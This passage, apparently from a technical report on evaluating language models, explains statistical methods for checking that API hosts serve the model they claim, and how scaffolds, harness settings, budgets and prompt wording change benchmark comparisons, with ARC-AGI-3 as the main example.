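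It does not prove that the answers are worse, either. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, differences in accuracy explained only about 39% of the variation in MMD. For example, Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B and a 4-bit copy of the same model both solved under 10% of the tasks, so a benchmark score would hardly distinguish them, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense with long strings of exclamation marks.

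### Getting more out of each request

Sending the same prompt ten times costs money, and a dishonest provider could recognise the repetition and answer those requests with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use ordinary user questions and send each one to the API only once. For each question, the auditor also generates answers, typically 100, with a local copy of the model. The auditor scores every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens each of its tokens appears, averaged on a logarithmic scale. If the API's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 local answers, its rank is 0.37.

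For a faithful endpoint, the ranks from many prompts spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the API often chooses tokens that the local model finds unlikely, they pile up near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness. For n prompts, with the ranks sorted from lowest to highest,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With four prompts, evenly spaced ranks of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give the lowest possible Cramér–von Mises statistic, 0.02, while ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61. Zhu and colleagues detected quantized, fine-tuned and replaced models more often with this rank test than with the MMD test, using the same number of API requests. But the auditor needs the named model's weights and enough hardware to run them.

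Both tests treat the randomness of sampling as noise and average it out over many answers. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of it. Engines such as vLLM pick a token by adding a random number *g*ᵢ to the score *z*ᵢ of every candidate and taking the one with the highest total:

chosen token = the *i* with the largest *z*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. An auditor with the weights and the seed can therefore work out which token the provider should have chosen at every step. Over 98% of tokens match exactly. For the rest, the auditor records how far the provider's token fell short of the expected one. Harmless rounding errors mostly produce tiny shortfalls, while a wrong temperature or altered weights produce larger or more frequent ones.

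With this method, Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a 4-bit copy from an honest deployment almost perfectly after 300 tokens, or about two paragraphs. But the provider has to use a known seed and the expected sampling procedure. If it doesn't, the auditor can send requests at temperature 0, where the random numbers have no effect. The team tried this on commercial hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Differences in hardware also limit the method. When the honest deployments included two types of GPU, a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to detect for one of the models.

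*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs neither weights nor seeds because it tests only whether an endpoint has changed since the last check. B3IT uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied for the highest score. Suppose the tie is exact and a small change to the model raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an auditor would need hundreds of thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to 73%, which a few dozen samples can reveal. If one token is clearly ahead, the model picks it every time at low temperature, both before and after the change, so sampling would not reveal the change.

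Such prompts are easy to find. B3IT sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature the endpoint accepts and keeps those that produce more than one first token. On most commercial endpoints, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. After that, checking for a change costs about a thirtieth as much as with the next cheapest method that relies only on text. The researchers tested B3IT on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. A test this sensitive can also react to new hardware or a software update that makes no difference to users, so an alarm justifies rerunning the benchmark but not yet distrusting it.

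### Tool calls and reasoning effort

Developers of open-weight models have their own reason to check hosts, since users tend to blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, published the *K2 Vendor Verifier* in response to many complaints about tool calls. The test sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own API.

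The main measure is whether the provider's copy calls a tool on the same requests as the official one. If both call a tool on TP requests, only the provider's copy on FP, and only the official one on FN, the agreement is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Repeated runs of the official API don't fully match, because sampling is random. For the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, agreement between runs averaged 84%, with a low of 82.71%, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. The second measure is the share of calls whose arguments have the required structure. The table shows some results from November 2025.

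| Provider or engine | Responses with a tool call | Agreement (F1) | Valid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | at least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | at least 80% | 76.00% |
| Together | 1,266 | at least 80% | 71.96% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.52% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.60% | 84.47% |

Groq's tool calls were all valid but came at the wrong times, while Together made calls at about the right times but malformed more than a quarter of them. For a newer model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the provider Chutes called a tool 3,657 times, compared with 1,958 for the official API, and scored 68.10%. These figures imply that Chutes made nearly all the calls it should have and about 1,700 it should not have, a fault that a multiple-choice benchmark would not have revealed.

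The vLLM row shows that a poor result need not mean bad faith. vLLM is an open-source engine with no customers to cheat, yet 24% of its calls were malformed. Moonshot recommends that hosts force the output into the required structure as the model writes it. It also says its own API corrects the labels of earlier tool calls before the model sees them, while other hosts had been passing on the faulty labels. The test therefore compares hosts with Moonshot's whole backend, including software that doesn't come with the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer used the verifier to debug the engine.

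Moonshot AI has since extended the test to six checks. According to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong sampling settings caused many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported, so the first check is whether the endpoint enforces the correct settings. Another check uses AIME problems because their long answers reveal memory and quantization faults that short benchmarks miss. All six take about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, but it has published the code for most of the checks. EvalScope, an evaluation harness, also includes the tool-call test as a benchmark.

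An endpoint can serve the right model but run it at a lower reasoning effort than the customer paid for, and detecting this needs a different approach. The risk is particularly high with relays, companies that resell access to other companies' APIs and can change a request on the way. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) compares a relay with itself by sending the same puzzle twice, in random order, once at the effort the customer pays for and once at a lower one. If the relay ignores the setting, both answers come from the same process, so each is equally likely to be the better one.

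The auditor starts with a score of 1 and repeatedly bets a fraction *f* of it that the paid answer is better. A win multiplies the score by 1 + *f*, a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If each bet is a fair coin toss, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore stop and certify the relay as soon as the score reaches 20, and will wrongly certify a cheating relay at most 5% of the time. Seven straight wins, which have a probability of 1 in 128 under a fair coin, can be enough. The shortest certification took 14 requests.

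Zhang and colleagues could certify 20 of 27 models this way. A model can be certified only if more reasoning visibly improves its answers to the puzzles. Six of seven commercial relays failed on at least one model. Some had lowered the reasoning effort, and others had raised it on low-effort requests, which increases the bill when the relay charges by the token. A pass shows less than the paper claims, however, because it establishes only that the relay gave the higher-effort request more reasoning than the lower-effort one. A relay that ran "max" requests at "high" would still pass a comparison with "low". Comparing "max" with "high" would catch it, but neighbouring levels usually differ less in quality, so the test would need more requests.

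### When an honest provider fails the test

Hosts can change the text a model writes without changing the model, for example by adding a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message), a different default temperature or a repetition penalty. With enough samples, a test for identical distributions will detect any of these changes. Rejecting H₀ is then correct, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the host has substituted another model.

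*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by changing only the system message, not the weights or sampling settings, for five small open-weight models. The table shows how many of the five each test wrongly declared to be a different model. MET is the MMD test of Gao and colleagues, and RUT is the rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues.

| System message | MET | RUT | AgentProv |
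|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Customer-service instructions, about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Hidden additions of this kind are common. Wang and colleagues compared the input token counts that 75 OpenRouter endpoints reported with the counts expected from each model's official chat template, and 44% did not match. Anyone can do this check before running a more elaborate test.

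The AgentProv method compares endpoints by which tools their models pick rather than the text they write. The auditor offers several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and asks the model to schedule a meeting. Models have stable preferences among such tools, probably from training, and a few extra words in the prompt rarely change them. The auditor repeats this 50 times in each of 20 situations, then adds up the squared differences between the two endpoints in the share of picks each tool gets. The method distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and never flagged a model as different when comparing it with itself under the same conditions.

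Of nine commercial endpoints, AgentProv accepted seven, RUT accepted two and MET accepted one. Nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts are right. For Qwen3 8B, both text-based tests, RUT and MET, rejected an endpoint that had no detectable hidden prompt, while AgentProv accepted it. The disagreement could come from a harmless sampling setting, or from a compressed copy of the model that still tends to choose the same tools. A provider can also easily evade AgentProv by mixing models. When Wang and colleagues simulated a provider that answered half of its GPT-4o requests with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, AgentProv did not detect the substitution.

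Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address that case. They define an honest provider as one that runs the right model under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which include various temperatures, penalties and a default system prompt. The auditor uses the weights to calculate how surprising each answer is. If *s*ₜ is minus the logarithm of the probability of the *t*-th token, and the model's own probabilities imply an average of *H*ₜ and a variance of σₜ² for that quantity, then the answer's score is

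z = Σₜ (*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

A typical answer scores near 0, and a score above 3 is rare. A provider's choice of temperature shifts the scores by making all the answers somewhat more or less surprising. The auditor removes most of this shift by first finding the temperature at which the scores are centred on 0. If another model wrote 20 of 200 answers, many of those 20 will still have unusually high scores. The auditor counts the scores above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than the legitimate configurations would produce. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 in 200.

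Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that they considered honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at any of them. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, they detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. After being recalibrated to tolerate the same legitimate configurations, MET and RUT never detected the main substitutes at this 10% substitution rate. The false-alarm figure depends on the 26 endpoints being honest, which the researchers judged from the providers' statements and a short test.

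API-TAIL's results also depend heavily on its list of legitimate configurations. Omitting repetition and presence penalties from the list raised false alarms at the model developer's own endpoint to 27%. One endpoint whose provider openly adds a system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, even though the list included a default system prompt. API-TAIL therefore handles sampling settings and partial substitution well but added prompts less well, while AgentProv has the opposite strengths. Before accusing a provider of substitution, an auditor should probably run both tests and then ask the provider for an explanation.

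Someone who only wants to know whether a benchmark score belongs to the model can be stricter. A hidden system prompt can change the score even when the host is serving the right model. A rejection by the simplest MMD test, whatever its cause, is therefore reason enough to use another host or a reference deployment.

### Proprietary models

The rank-based test, DiFR and API-TAIL all need the weights, so outsiders can't use them on a proprietary model. The remaining methods need only answers from a source the auditor trusts, such as the developer's official API when a reseller claims to offer a proprietary model. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with OpenAI's own API this way, and all nine matched.

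*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheap way to test whether an endpoint serves the model it names, using facts that the model only just knows. Most models agree on common facts, and a model may give a different answer each time when asked about very obscure ones. On some questions in between, a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes the same wrong one, while other models answer differently. On such questions, the four models examined matched their own earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

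The auditor first measures how often the official API gives different answers to the same question, and flags a reseller only if its answers differ from the official ones significantly more often than that. In trials with 16 commercial endpoints, Fang and colleagues detected all 155 substitutions that could have saved a reseller money or trouble, with no false alarms. In the field they flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, most of them for expensive proprietary models. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the questions are ready.

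None of this tests the official API itself, which outsiders can compare only with its own past answers or another licensed host. Gao and colleagues suggested using past answers, and Chauvin and colleagues designed B3IT for that purpose. As an example of such changes, Chauvin's group cites Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, where altered system prompts went live three times in 2025 because of rogue employees or faulty updates. To look for changes like these, an evaluator has to save raw answers when running the original benchmark, since a stored score is much less sensitive. B3IT's most sensitive version can't be used on interfaces that reject a temperature setting, as Anthropic's now does, but the MMD test can still compare saved answers with new ones.

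In principle, a developer could use a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to prove that each answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing them. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. At that speed, the proof for a 500-token answer would take 15 days.

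## Identical conditions or the best conditions for each model

Even when both endpoints serve the right model, an evaluator testing agents has to choose a scaffold, its tools, the interface it uses to call the model, and a limit on how much work the model may do. In a standardised comparison, these choices are the same for every model. In an elicited comparison, each model gets the best set-up anyone can find for it. The two methods can rank the same models in opposite orders, as they did in late 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games.

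### The case for each

The argument for identical conditions has three premises:

1. A score depends on the model and on everything around it.
2. If everything around two models is the same, only the models (and chance) can explain a difference between their scores.
3. Someone choosing between two models wants to know about the models, not about the skill of whoever set them up.

The weak point is the step from a difference between scores to a difference in ability. Write the score of model *m* in scaffold *h* as

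s(m, h) = a(m) + b(h) + c(m, h)

where a is the model's general ability, b is how much the scaffold helps every model, and c is how well this scaffold suits this model in particular. When A and B run in the same scaffold, the difference between their scores is

s(A, h) − s(B, h) = [a(A) − a(B)] + [c(A, h) − c(B, h)]

The shared benefit b cancels out, but the fit c remains. When a developer trains its model to work a certain way, the model does better in scaffolds that work that way and worse in others.

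The argument for the best conditions starts from the user:

1. Users can choose a model's scaffold and settings, and have every reason to choose ones that suit it.
2. A model can do at least as well as it does in any one set-up, so each score is only a lower bound on its ability.
3. Two lower bounds don't show which model is more capable, because one may be close to the model's limit and the other far below it.

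The evaluator should search for each model's best set-up, but can only find the best of those they try, which favours models that get more attempts. Suppose five set-ups are equally good and each score has a random error of about 2 points. The highest of the five scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average, so a model tested with five set-ups will, on average, appear better than an equally good model tested with one.

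Developers can also tune a harness to the test instead of the model. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an experiment with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who built the harness had solved part of the problem themselves.

### How much the scaffold changes

Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. When CAISI tested four models on this benchmark with one scaffold in April 2026, their scores ranged only from 73% for GPT-5.4 mini to 81% for GPT-5.5, with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 74%. Epoch AI thinks scaffolds matter most for weaker models, so newer models may vary less. Even so, using a good scaffold for one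 model and a poor one for another could easily reverse their order. CAISI warns that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget, so its 74% for DeepSeek is not directly comparable with a score that another developer reports for its own model.

In *Just a wrapper* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied more benchmarks. They used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several scaffolds and records accuracy and cost. The data cover 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Most comparisons are between a general-purpose scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code, and a scaffold built for the benchmark.

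In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance normally falls about tenfold a year, so switching scaffolds saved as much as roughly two years of price declines. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from research, the specialised scaffold made models consistently more accurate and cheaper. In the equation above, that is mostly an effect of b, which does not change how the models compare. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others, which is an effect of c. Rankings stayed much the same on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but changed substantially on most of the other benchmarks.

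Gundlach and colleagues also calculated that scaffolds explain more of the variation in accuracy than models do, after allowing for cost and benchmark. That result depends heavily on which scaffolds are in the data. A poor baseline makes every alternative look important, and the researchers acknowledge that a different baseline would have given different results. They also note that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

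Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may be training its models in Claude Code and adjusting Claude Code to suit them, though their data can't confirm this. If so, an open-weight model is at a disadvantage when each model is tested under its best conditions, unless somebody has done similar work for it. A buyer may not mind, since they get the benefit of Anthropic's work along with the model.

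The interface between scaffold and model also affects scores. Epoch AI cites OpenAI as reporting that its models score up to 3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified through its newer Responses API than through the shared Chat Completions format, while MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench. The benchmarks differ, and both companies want evaluators to use their own interfaces. But if the figures are even roughly right, a harness that sends every request in the shared format lowers some developers' scores much more than others'.

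### ARC-AGI-3

The clearest demonstration comes from ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. An agent plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans can solve every game. Agents are scored against a human baseline, and a solution that takes more actions earns less.

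The official harness was deliberately plain, with the same system prompt for every model and no tools. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI examined the runs, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes of the low score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

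OpenAI reran the test with two settings from its own products: retained reasoning, which keeps the model's earlier thinking available, and compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he still rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every API user. This distinction is sensible because it lets evaluators adapt the set-up to the model but not to the test. Chollet conceded that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but found this tolerable if evaluators report the settings and the cost.

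The headline of that article illustrates a different problem, because OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% came from the semi-private set that ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard. Opus 5 also ran in the official harness and, because the testing window was short, only at high reasoning effort (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The two scores therefore can't show which model was better.

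ARC Prize now uses two harnesses and labels their results separately. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward visible notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives the semi-private scores and costs of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at six levels of reasoning effort.

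| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

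Astra scored higher at its lowest effort setting with the adapter than at its maximum effort setting without it. It also cost less to run with the adapter at every effort level. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% without naming the harness in the same sentence. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected, and was right that readers needed both numbers. But the headline goes too far, because the model contributed as well as the harness. With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% on the public games, and Astra also did far better than its predecessor without the adapter.

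Models released in October and November make the comparison even harder. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard scores below and the adapted scores for the OpenAI and Google models. The adapted score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table. That table has no harness labels, but the score is too high to be the standard one, so it presumably comes from the adapter.

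| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The three models are 31.4 points apart in the Standard harness but only 2.5 points apart with the adapter.

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the Standard harness and trails it by about 2 with the adapter. Someone building an agent that remembers only its own visible notes therefore has some reason to prefer Fable 5.2 for tasks like these games. The Standard lead doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is better at learning new games, because GPT-6.2 Astra loses more points when the harness removes its earlier reasoning.

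GPT-6.2's 100% shows that it can complete this set of games efficiently, and its lower score in the other harness isn't evidence against that. The adapted scores are weak evidence of which model is best, because all three are too close to the maximum to distinguish the models well, and ARC Prize publishes a single run instead of an average. GPT-6.2's 100% is not comparable to Fable 5.2's 81.2%, because the two scores come from different harnesses.

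Readers can make the same mistake with open-weight models. ARC Prize's results table lists the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. If the DeepSeek score comes from the Standard harness, the comparable score for GPT-6.2 is 70.3%. The gap is still very large, but it measures how the models perform with limited memory. An evaluator could build an equivalent adapter for DeepSeek, because open-weight models can return their full reasoning as text.

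With more effort, open-weight models can do far better than their low scores on the main leaderboard. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent system around the open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed the model to run on one GPU, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The agents test guesses about a game's rules with short series of actions and store what they learn in files. This result does not put Qwen ahead of GPT-6.2's standard score, because the competition uses different games and Frieder designed the system for this benchmark.

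Proprietary models can also gain from a richer scaffold. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard and 99.95% with Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents. Outside teams normally have access only to the public games, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

### What an equal budget can mean

Agents can keep working for a long time, so evaluators who use the same scaffold for every model also need to set the same limit on how much work each can do. They can set this limit in tokens, money, time, turns or reasoning effort, but two models matched on one of these will usually differ on the others.

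Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) includes results from APEX-Agents, the company's test of office work in law, banking and consulting. Both models ran in the same kind of scaffold:

| Model | Score | Tokens on average | Steps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 45.0% ± 4.1 | 924,000 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% ± 3.9 | 3,100,000 | 59.4 |

A limit of a million tokens or 30 steps would probably have cut short many more of Gemini's attempts than Fable's, and Gemini might have lost its small lead. A dollar limit could favour either model, depending on their prices.

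Spending is hard to equalise because the price of a token depends on whether it is new input, stored input or output. At every step, an agent resends the whole conversation so far, and hosts charge less for text they have already processed and stored. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a million tokens cost $0.0145 as stored input and $3.48 as output, a ratio of 1 to 240. For GPT-5.4 mini, the prices were $0.075 and $4.50, a ratio of 1 to 60. DeepSeek therefore has a relative price advantage in long tasks where most tokens are stored input. On tasks that both models solved, CAISI found that DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

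CAISI sets its budgets in weighted tokens. The purpose of weighting is to let a cheap token use up less of the budget than an expensive one:

weighted tokens = w₁ × new input + w₂ × stored input + w₃ × output

CAISI defines its own version in an earlier report, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*. To use invented weights, suppose each new token read counts as 0.25, each stored token reread as 0.025 and each token written as 1. An agent that reads 200,000 new tokens, rereads 2 million stored ones and writes 100,000 then uses 50,000 + 50,000 + 100,000 = 200,000 weighted tokens, compared with a raw count of 2.3 million. Without the weights, rereading would take up most of the budget. But the two developers' price ratios differ, so no single set of weights can match what both models cost.

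CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American models in its comparison 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and a million on its two hardest agent benchmarks. All the models ran in Inspect's built-in ReAct agent, a loop in which the model reasons about the next step, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. However, CAISI ran DeepSeek with the developer's recommended settings, including maximum thinking and preserved internal reasoning. This combination of a shared agent and model-specific settings avoids the fault that OpenAI found in the ARC-AGI-3 harness.

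Equal time limits favour whichever model has the faster host. They make more sense when everyone uses the same hardware, as in the ARC Prize competition, where Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 system had one GPU for nine hours. Proprietary models can't take part in a test like that.

Equal effort settings don't guarantee equal spending either, even for one model. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost nearly twice as much with no reasoning as at maximum effort, possibly because a model that doesn't plan ahead needs more moves. Every run in the Astra table also cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. If ARC Prize had enforced the limit, it would have measured how far Astra could get before reaching it.

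An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by setting a generous limit and counting how many attempts reach it. If almost none do, the choice of unit hardly matters. If many do, scores at several budgets are more informative than a score at one, because a model that is behind at a small budget may be ahead at a large one.

### Default instructions and the agent's workspace

Two models can also receive different instructions even when the evaluator sends them the same ones. The French government's compar:IA website shows visitors two anonymous answers to their question and asks which they prefer. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the open-weight models on the site at first ran without system prompts, while proprietary models typically came with default instructions. One open-weight model, Chocolatine, needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably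 with the others. The site has since made its policy on system prompts more consistent, but some of its more than 250,000 votes date from before the change. Termignon and colleagues think the difference may have disadvantaged open-weight models, but they don't estimate by how much.

An evaluator can send both models the same explicit system prompt, but that doesn't necessarily remove instructions the provider has added. Termignon and colleagues also note that they can't tell whether a proprietary API routes requests between models or uses tools internally.

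Agents need a workspace as well, usually a container or virtual machine with the files and programs for the task. If it has too little memory, a test can crash even though the model's code is correct, and this will affect an agent that runs several programs at once more than one that runs them one at a time. Sometimes the workspace doesn't work at all. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its models o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

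An agent with internet access may find the benchmark's answers online. Evaluators can block known sites, but they have to keep updating the list. Epoch AI considers the environment's effect moderate compared with the scaffold's, unless the environment is broken or lets agents cheat on many tasks.

### Reporting both comparisons

Which score to emphasize depends on the decision it will inform. To predict how models will perform in practice, Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing them in the scaffold that will be used. To find the most the models can do, they recommend trying several scaffolds and taking the best score. A company with an existing agent would give most weight to scores in that agent. A government assessing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack would want the best score across scaffolds, because an attacker can also choose the scaffold.

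An evaluator who runs both comparisons should publish a score for every model under each condition, as in the ARC-AGI-3 table above, along with enough detail for readers to judge whether the conditions were fair:

- the version of the scaffold, the interface, and whether the model kept its reasoning between steps
- the system prompt, tools and reasoning effort, including any defaults the evaluator left in place
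- how many set-ups the evaluator tried for each model, and who chose them
- the budget and its unit, what each model actually spent, and how many attempts ran out
- the test set, the number of runs, and any tasks that failed for technical reasons

The evaluator should choose each model's best set-up on one group of tasks and measure its score on another. Otherwise, luck and overfitting in that choice will inflate the elicited score. If nobody has tried to find a better set-up for the open-weight model, the evaluator should leave its entry in the elicited column blank. Entering the standard score there would suggest that the model can't do better, when nobody has tested whether it can.

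## How prompt wording and answer format change the comparison

Even without tools or a scaffold, an evaluator has to decide how to word a question and which answer format to request. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's score changes when the evaluator rewords or reformats the prompt without changing the task. A prompt, like a scaffold, can suit one model better than another, and an evaluator who uses only one prompt can't detect this.

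Suppose models A and B answer the same questions with three different prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 74 | 78 | 74 |
| Model B | 66 | 76 | 74 | 72 |
| A's lead | 4 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

An evaluator who happened to use prompt 2 would conclude that B is better. To see why, split each score into parts:

score = average + model effect + prompt effect + model-by-prompt interaction + noise

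The average of all six scores is 73. The model effect is +1 for A and −1 for B. The two models together average 68, 75 and 76 on the three prompts, so the prompt effects are −5, +2 and +3. The rest of each score is interaction and noise. On prompt 2, that remainder is −2 for A and +2 for B, so A's score is 73 + 1 + 2 − 2 = 74 and B's is 73 − 1 + 2 + 2 = 76.

When we subtract B's score from A's, the average and the prompt effect cancel because both models share them, but the interaction remains. On prompt 2, the model effects put A ahead by 2, but the interaction shifts the difference by 4 in B's favor, so B scores 2 higher.

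If the evaluator runs each prompt only once, the interaction between model and prompt can't be separated from noise. Repeated runs separate them, because noise varies from run to run while the interaction stays the same. Running prompt 2 a hundred times therefore measures model B's lead on that prompt very precisely, but doesn't show which model leads on other prompts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) makes this point about models used as graders. It also warns that rewording a prompt to add a marking criterion creates a different test.

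*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which two prompts are variants of each other only if they share the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Much research on prompt sensitivity changes several of these at once, which partly explains why the findings seem to conflict.

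### How often the ranking changes

In 2024, Sclar and colleagues showed that changing a prompt's capitalization, spacing or separators could significantly affect a model's score, and Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the instructions could change how models ranked.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by adding a layer to lm-evaluation-harness that alters the questions of existing benchmarks. Some alterations, such as typos and extra spaces, affect words. Others pad the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, add material such as a persona, or paraphrase the question. The table shows how many percentage points five of the models lost on the worst alteration of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

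| Model | Words | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and spacing changes lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points. Most of that drop is common to all the models, so it would change one model's lead over another by at most 3 points. Padding lowered GPT-5's score by less than 1 point and Llama 3.1 8B's by more than 21, which changes the gap between them by more than 20 points.

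A single alteration to the prompt changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between models that were almost level. Quotation marks and blank lines disturbed the order most, and splitting words much less. Evaluators rarely put typos or stray quotation marks in their prompts, so 63% probably overestimates how often an ordinary choice of wording changes a ranking. Paraphrasing, the alteration closest to that choice, lowered most models' scores by about a point or less, though GPT-5 was an exception.

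Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in whether a model gets an item right:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within an item across prompts

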